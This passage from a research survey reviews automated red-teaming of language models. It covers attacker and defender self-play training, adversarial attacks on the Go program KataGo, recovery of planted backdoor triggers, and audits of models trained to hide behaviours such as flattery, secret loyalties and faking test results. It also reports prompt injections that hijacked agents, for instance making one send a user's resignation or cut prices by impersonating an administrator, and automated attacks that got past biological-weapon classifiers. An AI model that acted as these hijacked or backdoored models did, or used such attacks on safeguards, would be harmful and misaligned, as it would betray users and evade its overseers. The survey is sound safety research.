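Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied PSRO to this problem in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. They built one pool of attackers and one of defenders, all from the same 3-billion-parameter model. Each conversation had three turns. The first prompt came from a human-written collection, and the attacker wrote the other two. A toxicity model scored each answer, and scores above zero counted as harmful. The attacker's reward was this score plus a bonus for variety, and the defender's reward was the negative of the attacker's.

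In each round, a new attacker started from the same fine-tuned model as the earlier ones and trained with PPO against frozen defenders drawn from the pool. A new defender then trained in the same way against frozen attackers. Each attacker therefore trained against fixed weights, as in a frozen-target test, but the mixture of defenders changed from one attacker to the next.

Ma and colleagues tracked progress by *exploitability*, here the total that the two sides could gain by switching to their best responses. For a defender mixture *d* and an attacker mixture *a* in a zero-sum game, it equals

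$$\mathrm{Expl}(d,a)=\max_{a'}V(d,a')-\min_{d'}V(d',a),$$

where V is the attacker's average payoff. This is the gap between the ceiling and the floor in double oracle. It fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 rounds, which the researchers took as a sign that the pools had come close to an equilibrium. Because the responses were learned, the true gap may be larger. The figure also describes only the final mixtures. Someone testing a frozen target *d*₀ wants to know the largest possible V(*d*₀, *a*′), and a small gap between two later pools puts no limit on that.

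The pools produced attackers that worked better against the original defender, whose failure rate rose from 40% against the starting attacker to 70% against the last one. When the final pools played each other, about 10% of the attackers' prompts succeeded.

An attacker trained only against the fixed original defender reached an average toxicity score of +10.02 against that defender, but −6.90 against defenders from the game. Attackers from the game scored +7.43 against a defender that had trained against a fixed attacker. Models from the game therefore beat opponents trained against a fixed model. But the two kinds of attacker never faced the same defender in these matches, so we can't tell from these scores which kind a tester of the original model should use.

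### Three later designs

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, replaced the pools with a single model that plays both attacker and defender. In their method, Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and each role reasons in private before it writes. The method includes harmless requests so that the defender can't win by refusing everything.

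*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, a method from December 2025 that uses separate attacker and defender models and updates both at every step. The attacker tries to get a harmful request answered or a harmless one deflected. The game isn't zero-sum, because an attacker rewarded for any bad answer could win by making the defender produce gibberish.

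*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Microsoft, June 2026) describes AdvGRPO, which also uses two models but updates them in turn, ten steps at a time. The attacker first trains alone against a frozen model, so it is already fairly capable when the defender starts to learn.

### Success on other models

The oldest of these experiments provides the best evidence that attackers become stronger when the target learns too. Ma and colleagues ran four attackers against eight open models that none of the attackers had trained against. The table gives success rates on the third turn.

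| Target | Before reinforcement learning | Trained against a fixed defender | From the game, round 5 | From the game, round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 7B | 28% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| Zephyr 7B | 31% | 24% | 23% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 10% | 9% | 28% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9% | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| Nous-Hermes-2 Mixtral | 21% | 26% | 29% | 53% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 4% | 1% | 11% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 4% | 1% | 16% |
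| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The attacker trained against a fixed defender averaged 12%, slightly below the 13% of the model it started from, so what it had learned about its own target was of little use against other models. The round-12 attacker averaged 32% and had the highest rate on every model. It had trained against a harder mixture of defenders than the others, but it had started from the same weights, so it had not inherited the previous eleven rounds of training.

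However, the round-5 attacker averaged only 14%, and the researchers picked both attackers to show how aggressive members of the pool could be. It would be fairer to compare the round-12 attacker with the best of a dozen attackers trained separately against the fixed defender.

Tava's comparison of single runs and OpenAI's experience with GPT-Red point the same way.

AdvGame's attacker has had a narrower test. Paulus and colleagues gave it ten attempts at each HarmBench request and counted a request as broken if any attempt worked. On the original Qwen2.5-7B, it broke 55.6%. PAIR and TAP, two search attackers that rewrite prompts in plain language, broke 45.0% and 48.8%, and GCG, which uses the target's gradients to build strings of characters, broke 61.6%. On the original Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame's attacker came last of the four, at 34.4%. Neither model was really new to it, since the target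 it trained against had started as a copy of the same model. The closest to an outside target was a Qwen model hardened with Self-RedTeam, on which it broke 40.9%, about the same as TAP. None of the other attackers was trained against the frozen original, so the results don't isolate the effect of training against a target that also learns.

The main Self-RedTeam experiments measured how varied the attacks were and how safe the defender became, but not whether the attacker could break other models.

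AdvGRPO's transfer results are the most impressive, but its attackers were trained against a frozen GPT-4.1. In multi-turn attacks, the largest attacker succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three smaller models it hadn't been trained against. The researchers found that training against a relatively strong target made attacks transfer better. Freezing the target evidently doesn't prevent transfer, and the choice of target may matter more than whether it learns. The figures can't be compared directly with those of Ma and colleagues, who used other targets, a smaller attacker and a different judge.

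### Variety

In an example from Ma and colleagues, about 55% of the prompts from an attacker trained against a fixed target asked about stealing, and another 23% asked about killing. The attackers from their game differed more from one another. Violence was the main topic of 26% of one attacker's prompts, but of no more than 6% of the prompts from any of the other four. These attackers were also rewarded for variety, so the target's learning can't fully explain the difference.

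Self-RedTeam allows a closer comparison because it also trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the lone attacker's attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rare ones, was 1.9 for the lone attacker and 4.6 in self-play.

But self-play without the private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all, so a learning defender was not enough by itself to make the attacks varied. These figures cover the attacks that the models wrote, whether or not they worked. By the end of self-play, the defender was answering almost all of them safely, so a tester would have to replay them on the original model to learn how many different failures they trigger.

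The AdvGRPO researchers report that their attackers tended to collapse onto a few framings, mostly thrillers and crime novels in the published samples. They measured this in detail with a frozen target, but they suspect that the same narrowing limited what the defender learned in joint training. In Tava's runs, a learning target delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. Training against a target that learns therefore doesn't guarantee varied attacks, and testers who need variety should measure it separately.

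### Safer defenders

The evidence that joint training makes defenders safer is more direct, because several experiments changed only the attacker and measured the effect on the defender. In one version of AdvGame, the attacker learned to write in the required format but not to attack better. The Qwen defender trained with it failed on 16.6% of disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection, compared with 8.5% for the defender whose attacker kept learning. On DAN, a set of jailbreaks found online, the rates were 15.0% and 10.3%. On HarmBench's ready-made jailbreaks they were nearly equal, at 5.1% and 4.7%. The biggest gain was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain requests used in training.

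Self-RedTeam's results are similar but less consistent. On WildJailbreak, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model failed 50.5% of the time after training on fixed prompts and 37.2% after self-play. For the 7-billion-parameter model, self-play still helped on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench's jailbreaks or DAN.

AdvGRPO found that defenders failed less often when trained against stronger attackers. When the researchers skipped the attacker's initial training, the defender's average failure rate rose from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench and from 22.9% to 29.4% on DAN, over three runs each. They explain that blocking weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones, so a defender that starts level with its attacker soon dominates and has little left to learn from. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter attacker with one twice the size cut the defender's failures from 8.1% to 4.7% on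 HarmBench and from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak, with one run for each size. With the larger attacker, however, the defender answered only 88.8% of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, down from 95.6%, so some of the improvement may come from a greater readiness to refuse.

In all these comparisons, the researchers varied the attacker and let the target learn, whereas a frozen-target test keeps the target fixed. An attacker that is useful for training a defender may still be poor at finding the original model's failures, because much of its training went into beating versions of the defender that nobody plans to release.

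### A training partner and a new attacker

Papers on joint training often show the attacker's success rate falling towards zero, but this does not by itself show that the finished defender is nearly unbreakable. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender answers every prompt safely, but only for an equilibrium of an idealised version of their game. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, an attacker could send that prompt every time. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the pair wouldn't be at an equilibrium.

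The proof is sound for that game, but the researchers note that it doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. The partner's failure can't show that training has reached one, because the partner is only a learned best response.

During Self-RedTeam's training, the defender came to answer nearly 100% of its partner's attacks safely, but the trained defenders did much worse against X-Teaming, an attack that plans a conversation over several turns. On a set of 50 harmful requests, X-Teaming succeeded on 80% against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and on 66% against the 14-billion-parameter one. Before self-play the rates were 88% and 76%, so the training blocked the attack on only four or five more requests. Self-play had used single prompts, and what the defenders learned from them carried over poorly to longer conversations. Against PAIR, which refines a single prompt, self-play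 halved the larger model's failure rate, from 21.8% to 10.8%.

AdvGame's defenders were also safer against some new attackers than against others. The DAN figures come from a fixed set of prompts, while those in the other columns come from HarmBench requests.

| Defender | Its own partner | PAIR | TAP | GCG | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 42.0% |

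PAIR and TAP did about as well as the partner, so the defenders had learned to resist more than their partner's exact wordings. Against the original Qwen model, PAIR had succeeded 45.0% of the time. GCG did more than twice as well as the partner on both models. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately left GCG's unreadable strings out of the game, but that doesn't explain the success of DAN, whose prompts are in ordinary language. DAN still broke the Llama defender 42.0% of the time, down only slightly from 49.3% before training. A developer who looked only at the partner's 9.7% success rate would have missed this weakness to jailbreaks that were already public.

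An attacker trained alongside its target can also fail because it is weak or has narrowed to a few strategies. AdvGRPO saved its defender when the attacker's success rate stopped changing, because more training might only have fitted the defender to those few strategies. After that, the attacker's success rate could have kept falling without the defender becoming safer against other attackers.

A low success rate for the attacker trained alongside a defender shows only that the defender resists that attacker, at the strength and with the range of attacks it had when training ended. To find out how well the defender resists other attackers, a developer has to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it. The new attacks on the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame defenders described here were searches or fixed prompts. They are a useful check, but they don't show what an attacker could learn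 from a full training run against a frozen defender.

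## Tests in which the right answer is known

In the board game Go, researchers have repeatedly frozen a hardened program and trained new attackers against it. The rules determine who has lost, so an attacker can't succeed by fooling a judge. With language models, some researchers plant failures in the model, which lets them calculate an attacker's *recall*, the share of planted failures that it finds.

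### Attackers against a frozen Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. Their attackers learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could feed any position to its network and read the output, but couldn't see its weights. When an attacker searched ahead for its next move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A new attacker would have lost almost every game against the full program, so training started with early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved. Yin and colleagues later trained attackers against language models in similar stages.

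The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Even amateurs could beat the attacker, but it won against KataGo by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The win depended on the scoring rules for computer Go, under which KataGo lost a large territory because of a few stray stones. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, so even in Go, what counts as a failure depends partly on the choice of rules.

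The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the first attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker from scratch against the patched program, using 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training had used. The new attacker got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured it. It won 95.7% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human player.

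This attacker also won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo with the same amount of search. The patch had therefore led the researchers to a second failure mode that the original program already had, not one the patch created. A frozen-target test that patches a copy of a language model likewise needs to run the attacks found on the copy against the original. The second failure mode took 109 times as much compute to find as the first, so a tester who had allowed only enough compute for another attack of the first kind would have missed it.

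The attackers' results also depended on the version of KataGo. An attack learned early in training against an old version didn't transfer well to later ones, and the final attack didn't transfer well to the oldest version tested. However, the ring attack was a repeatable strategy. A Go expert on the team learned it from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

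In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. After 1,155 more processor-days of training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

### New attackers against hardened programs

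In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developers had continued to train it on positions from known attacks. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to learn. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's design caused its vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each frozen program.

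| Hardened program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Blocked recapture | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round defender | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
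| Nine-round defender | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed, although attacks on them took more compute or were less reliable. In the blocked-recapture attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because the rules forbade it. The attacker that used it was trained with 6% as much compute as its target, and the separate attacker against the nine-round defender was trained with less than 5%.

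In the nine-round series, weak attackers also made some defenders look more robust than they were. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did fairly badly against the defenders they had trained against. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat every defender in the series, even when the defenders searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier attackers had got stuck in local optima.

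The final defender beat all eight earlier attackers but lost to new ones that also captured rings. The new rings differed from the old in size, position and the shape of the stones inside, differences that hardly matter to a human player. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule. If a tester sorts failures by how they look to people, these variants count as one failure mode, and a developer may wrongly assume that fixing one fixes them all.

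In games where the players share a score, a low score is harder to interpret. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that an attacker can refuse to collect coins, which brings the score to zero whatever its partner does. The researchers designed a training method to avoid such sabotage. Their attacker still held a frozen partner to a score of 4.6, compared with 240 when the partner played with a copy of itself. One attack worked because the partner always relied on players moving around each other clockwise.

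Tests in Go can prove that an earlier attacker missed some of KataGo's weaknesses, but they can't measure what share it missed, because nobody has a complete list.

### Seven levels of defence

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) used a game called Gandalf, in which an attacker tries to get a secret password out of a language model. The attacker wins only if it returns the exact password, so scoring again needs no judge. The target was GPT-4o-mini behind seven fixed levels of defence. Level 1 has no protection, and level 2 only tells the model to keep the secret. Levels 3 and 4 check the model's answer, levels 5 and 6 check the incoming message, and level 7 combines all four checks.

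The researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write small attack programs rather than training the attackers. Each program contained a message for the target and code to extract the password from the target's reply. They compared four ways of running the search. The plain version repeatedly improved one program. The novelty version kept every program of a new kind, even if it performed badly. The quality-diversity version did the same, but when a program resembled an existing one, it kept only the better of the two. The baseline asked for new programs without giving Claude the results of earlier ones. Each search produced 300 programs, and the table gives median success rates over four runs.

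| Search | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity | 100% | 100% | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Novelty | 100% | 100% | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Plain | 100% | 100% | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| No feedback | 100% | 100% | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Feedback made the largest difference, since the three searches with feedback beat levels 1 to 6 and the baseline failed completely from level 5 on. Keeping a varied archive helped less. The quality-diversity search did better than the plain one at levels 4 to 6, but by at most 30 percentage points.

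Level 7 shows that a pool of specialists misses failures that need several techniques in the same attack, because a pool covers a failure mode only if at least one member can trigger it. The programs that beat the message checks disguised their request but let the password appear openly in the answer, where levels 3 and 4 would catch it, while those that beat the answer checks openly asked for a disguised password. If the quality-diversity search had combined its best attacks on the four checks without interference between them, the combined attack should have worked about 44% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 1.0 × 0.9). In a typical run, no program succeeded even once.

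The researchers also had the model write new defences and tested them against 18 strong attack programs from the first experiment. Within ten rounds, none of the 18 worked, even against defences from the baseline search. Tseng and colleagues likewise found it easy to defend a Go program against a fixed attack, but their defended programs still lost to newly trained attackers.

### Contests to recover planted triggers

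Testers who plant failures in a model have a complete list of those failures. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge ("trojan" is another name for a backdoor), the organisers fine-tuned a language model to produce 100 harmful strings, each in response to any of ten secret triggers. Contestants received all 100 strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80.

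Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. One measured how closely the model's output matched the harmful string when a contestant's trigger was used. The other was recall. If *T*_s is the set of true triggers for string *s* and *G*_s is the set of a contestant's guesses, then

$$\mathrm{Recall}(s)=\frac{1}{|T_s|}\sum_{t\in T_s}\;\max_{g\in G_s}\;\mathrm{BLEU}(g,t),$$

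where BLEU measures from 0 to 1 how many short runs of words two texts share. Each true trigger is compared with the guess that most resembles it.

The winning team scored 0.987 for output but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences of a similar kind would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because some of their words match by accident. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which revisits the contest, puts the best recall only 0.027 above chance. The contestants could therefore make the model produce almost any of the harmful strings, but they found practically none of the planted triggers.

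They did this with triggers that nobody had planted. The planted triggers often weren't local optima, so a search that started at one could have moved away from it.

Most contestants used searches, but *Reinforcement Learning-Driven LLM Agent for Automated Attacks on LLMs* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes training an attacker on the same task. The attacker had access only to the target's answers. Its reward combined both contest scores, so training directly rewarded resemblance to the true triggers. The best attacker scored 0.94 for output, but its recall of 0.15 was no better than chance. Two larger attackers reached a recall of 0.20 but scored below 0.4 for output.

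Such a result gives the right answer to a tester who wants to know whether the model can be made to produce a harmful string. But a developer who patches only the triggers the attacker found may leave every planted trigger working.

Contestants did better in a 2024 competition that had fewer backdoors and gave them more help. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) planted one trigger in each of five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Adding the trigger to any harmful request made the model comply. Contestants knew roughly how long the triggers were and had a scoring model to measure harm. One of the 12 entries recovered one trigger exactly and all of another except its final punctuation mark.

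The winning entry's five strings together achieved 91% of the planted triggers' effect on the harm score. For one model, its string worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. None of the top three contestants trained an attacker. The top two compared the five models to see which tokens' internal representations had changed most. They could do this because all five models came from the same original, an advantage testers seldom have. The third used a genetic search instead and achieved 65% of the effect.

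Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, used reinforcement learning to train a copy of a backdoored model to guess the model's trigger. They attached each guess to ten harmful requests and based the reward mainly on whether a frozen copy complied. Before this stage, even the best of 200 guesses had almost nothing in common with the true triggers. During training, the reward jumped within a few steps, much as it had in Nasr and colleagues' attack on Data Sentinel, and the model began to name its trigger accurately.

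The method requires the tester to know what kind of harm the backdoor causes and to be able to retrain the model, and most testers don't meet both requirements. Shen and colleagues also prepared the model by fine-tuning it on its original training data, including the poisoned examples, with prompts and answers reversed.

### Models with hidden behaviours

A planted failure can also be a general tendency that needs no secret phrase to trigger it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways.

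The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, with prompting but no further training. It questioned each target model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the target's internal activations helped less, and one lowered the rate to 22.3%.

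How the behaviours were planted mattered as much as which tools the investigator used. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

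Behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion, were easy to find. The investigator usually missed those that need a particular subject or user:

- One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In the easiest group, ordinary chat found it in 1 run out of 16, while the two best tools found it in 15.
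- Another was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely found it, and none of the tools that use the model's internals helped. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed it in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 on two of the models.
- A third was faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. One tool pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

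Different methods also missed different behaviours. Using ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Petri's results had led it to skip questions it would otherwise have asked. Running the two methods separately and pooling the findings would avoid that problem.

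Some planted loyalties are even harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five standard auditing techniques never detected a narrow loyalty unless the auditor knew whom it served.

An investigator can also achieve high recall by suspecting every model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 examine AuditBench models without telling it what to look for, and included an unmodified Llama model as a control. In one set-up, it concluded that the control had no hidden behaviour only 8% of the time, and otherwise usually reported a vague aim of keeping users engaged. With two other prompts, it cleared the control about half the time. AuditBench's investigator always had to make ten guesses, so its success rates don't show how often it would accuse a normal model.

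### How well planted failures represent natural ones

A low recall may also mean that the planting didn't work and the behaviour seldom appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against an ordinary Qwen3-14B before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model did. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all their Llama models showed the intended behaviour more than the original did, but that is a weaker requirement.

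Planted failures can be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning for one narrow behaviour leaves traces in a model's internals. A failure that emerged gradually from ordinary training may not leave such traces. Rando and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the training data to make their backdoors strong, and the two best entries in their competition exploited the resulting traces.

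Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. A secret trigger may be one exact string, and cryptography can make it impossible for any attacker to find, whereas natural failures usually have many triggers. For example, nobody planted the ring weakness in KataGo, and attackers found one variant of it after another.

Planting faults in a model can also add unintended ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models were writing the user's next message as well as their own. An error in the training data caused this, and the worst-affected model did so in 66.3% of test answers. They corrected the data and retrained the models. An attacker that reported this fault would have been right, but the benchmark would have marked the report wrong because the fault wasn't on the list of planted ones.

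For these reasons, a recall of 58% on AuditBench doesn't mean that the same method would find 58% of a production model's failures. The average success rate fell by more than half when the researchers changed only how they trained the models, and nobody knows which kind of training best imitates natural failures. Planted failures are more useful for comparing methods, if the comparison covers several ways of planting them. They can also reveal a weak method. If a pool misses planted failures that are known to be easy to trigger, the fact that it finds no others is poor evidence of safety.

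None of these experiments with planted failures trained a sequence of attackers and measured how recall grew as each one joined the pool. A tester could do this by planting several failures in copies of the frozen target, checking that they appear when triggered, and training the pool against those copies without telling the attackers what to look for. The tester should also run the pool on an unmodified copy, because any planted failure the pool appears to trigger there is either a false alarm or a fault the target already had.

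## Tests on production models

Tests on production models can show what automated attackers find in systems that people already use. They can't measure an attacker's recall, because nobody has a complete list of a commercial model's failures. Nearly all the published figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which built both the attackers and the targets, chose the tests and scored the results. OpenAI doesn't plan to release its attacker, so outsiders can't repeat its tests. Some independent work exists, such as *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with other attackers.

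### From the Atlas attacker to GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the agent in its Atlas web browser. The attacker sends a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the draft several times before committing to a final attack. OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from users, so outside attackers don't have this information.

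The attacker led the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI reported attack strategies that had not appeared in its human testing campaign or in outside reports. It shipped a version of the agent trained to resist the new attacks. It published no success rates, so the post doesn't show how much the attacker added to what people had found.

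GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applied the same idea to many kinds of agent. OpenAI started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker together with a population of defenders. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that training against a varied set of defenders, each robust to different attacks, made it search for each defender's particular weakness.

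In one experiment with only frozen targets, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, then replayed the attacks it found against each model on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work on the other models, so the attacker had adapted to its targets. A tester might therefore keep an attacker's attacks varied by training it against several frozen models at once. However, the experiment didn't measure whether the attacker found more kinds of failure in any one model, which is what someone testing a single frozen target needs.

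After training, OpenAI used GPT-Red on fixed models. GPT-Red's own weights were also fixed by then, so it worked as a search attacker with trained skills. It could write programs that tried many variants of an attack, and it sometimes had access to the probability the target assigned to each token. Wallace and colleagues tested the value of such access with an untrained attacker and found that revising one attack based on the target's replies worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

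### What GPT-Red found

OpenAI's main test of GPT-Red reused the scenarios of a public competition in which people attacked AI agents with indirect prompt injections. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers, according to OpenAI's post *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026). GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios.

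GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices, ordering stock and talking to customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on practical jobs, had installed the machine. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a close simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. By impersonating a trusted administrator, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

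This was one successful campaign against one agent, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. But after developing the attack on a copy, OpenAI confirmed it on the original, a step that many laboratory studies omit.

The coding-agent test is better evidence that training helped. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 both attacked OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini, and GPT-Red went on to harder data-theft tasks after GPT-5.5 had stalled. Both attackers used the same tools, could carry lessons from one task to the next, and ran three times from a fresh start. The difference in their results therefore came mainly from GPT-Red's training, although ten tasks is a small sample.

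OpenAI also credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, the *fake chain of thought*. The injected text imitates the target's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes for itself before it answers, and the target treats the injected text as its own reasoning. These attacks appeared later in training than simpler ones.

The attack was new to OpenAI when its model found it, but other people found the same weakness at about the same time. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that an outside team had used a very similar attack in a winning entry to a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI replied that its attacker had found the attack before the team first described it publicly, and added an acknowledgement to its paper. People also made thousands of such attempts in the late-2025 competition whose scenarios OpenAI reused.

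### How often GPT-5.6 still failed

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and reported in its post that the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The figures in the table vary widely, and this is the lowest nonzero one. The others come from the paper by Wallace and colleagues, except those for GPT-Red's strongest attacks, which OpenAI gave to MIT Technology Review.

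| Attacks | GPT-5.6 failure rate | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | – |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% | – |
| Saved fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% | 94.8% (GPT-5.1) |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% | Over 90% (GPT-5) |
| Difficult indirect injections kept out of training | Between 11% and 50%, depending on the set | – |
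| Indirect injections that people wrote for the competition | 0% | – |

The rates in the fifth row are high because OpenAI deliberately made that test hard. For one part, it trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. For others, it withheld whole datasets or all agentic coding data from training. These rates are a better measure of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks than the 0.05% is.

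The 0.05% also comes from GPT-Red, which had finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks. GPT-Red's weights never adapted to the new model, so the figure can't replace a test with a new attacker trained against the frozen GPT-5.6 Sol. Yin and colleagues trained attackers this way, and these broke GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna, though on different tasks. Even at a rate of 0.05%, attackers can succeed many times if they make enough attempts.

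Some of the recorded failures may not be real failures. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules to get answers that the automatic check marks as violations, although the model arguably did nothing wrong. They kept these attacks as one category of their direct-injection benchmark.

The same benchmark draws on something like a pool of attackers, since several of its categories come from separate training runs that each specialised in a different class of attack. One run produced fake chains of thought, another produced imitation conversations that tried to override the operator's instructions, and a third produced short, oddly formatted requests. OpenAI hasn't reported whether it steered the runs towards these classes or they narrowed by themselves. Either way, the runs together supplied more variety than any one of them would have.

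### Anthropic's automated system

Anthropic's most capable models run behind classifiers, separate models that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content, so an attacker has to get past both the model and its classifiers. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic paid outside testers through bug bounties to get past these classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about biological weapons. It then ran an automated attacker on the same questions against three generations of production classifiers.

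According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 pairs of question and classifier and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic judged the system's findings more substantial overall than those from the bounties, which was the standard it had set for the project.

In November, Anthropic published a longer account and named the system Anvil. The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (智东西) summarised it in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anvil also found three *universal jailbreaks*, templates that work on many questions with small changes. Anthropic rated them as more severe, on average and in the worst case, than the two best that people had submitted in the latest bounty. Universal jailbreaks had been difficult to find. *Constitutional Classifiers++*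 (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of testing on an earlier Anthropic system, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in the detail that an unprotected model would give.

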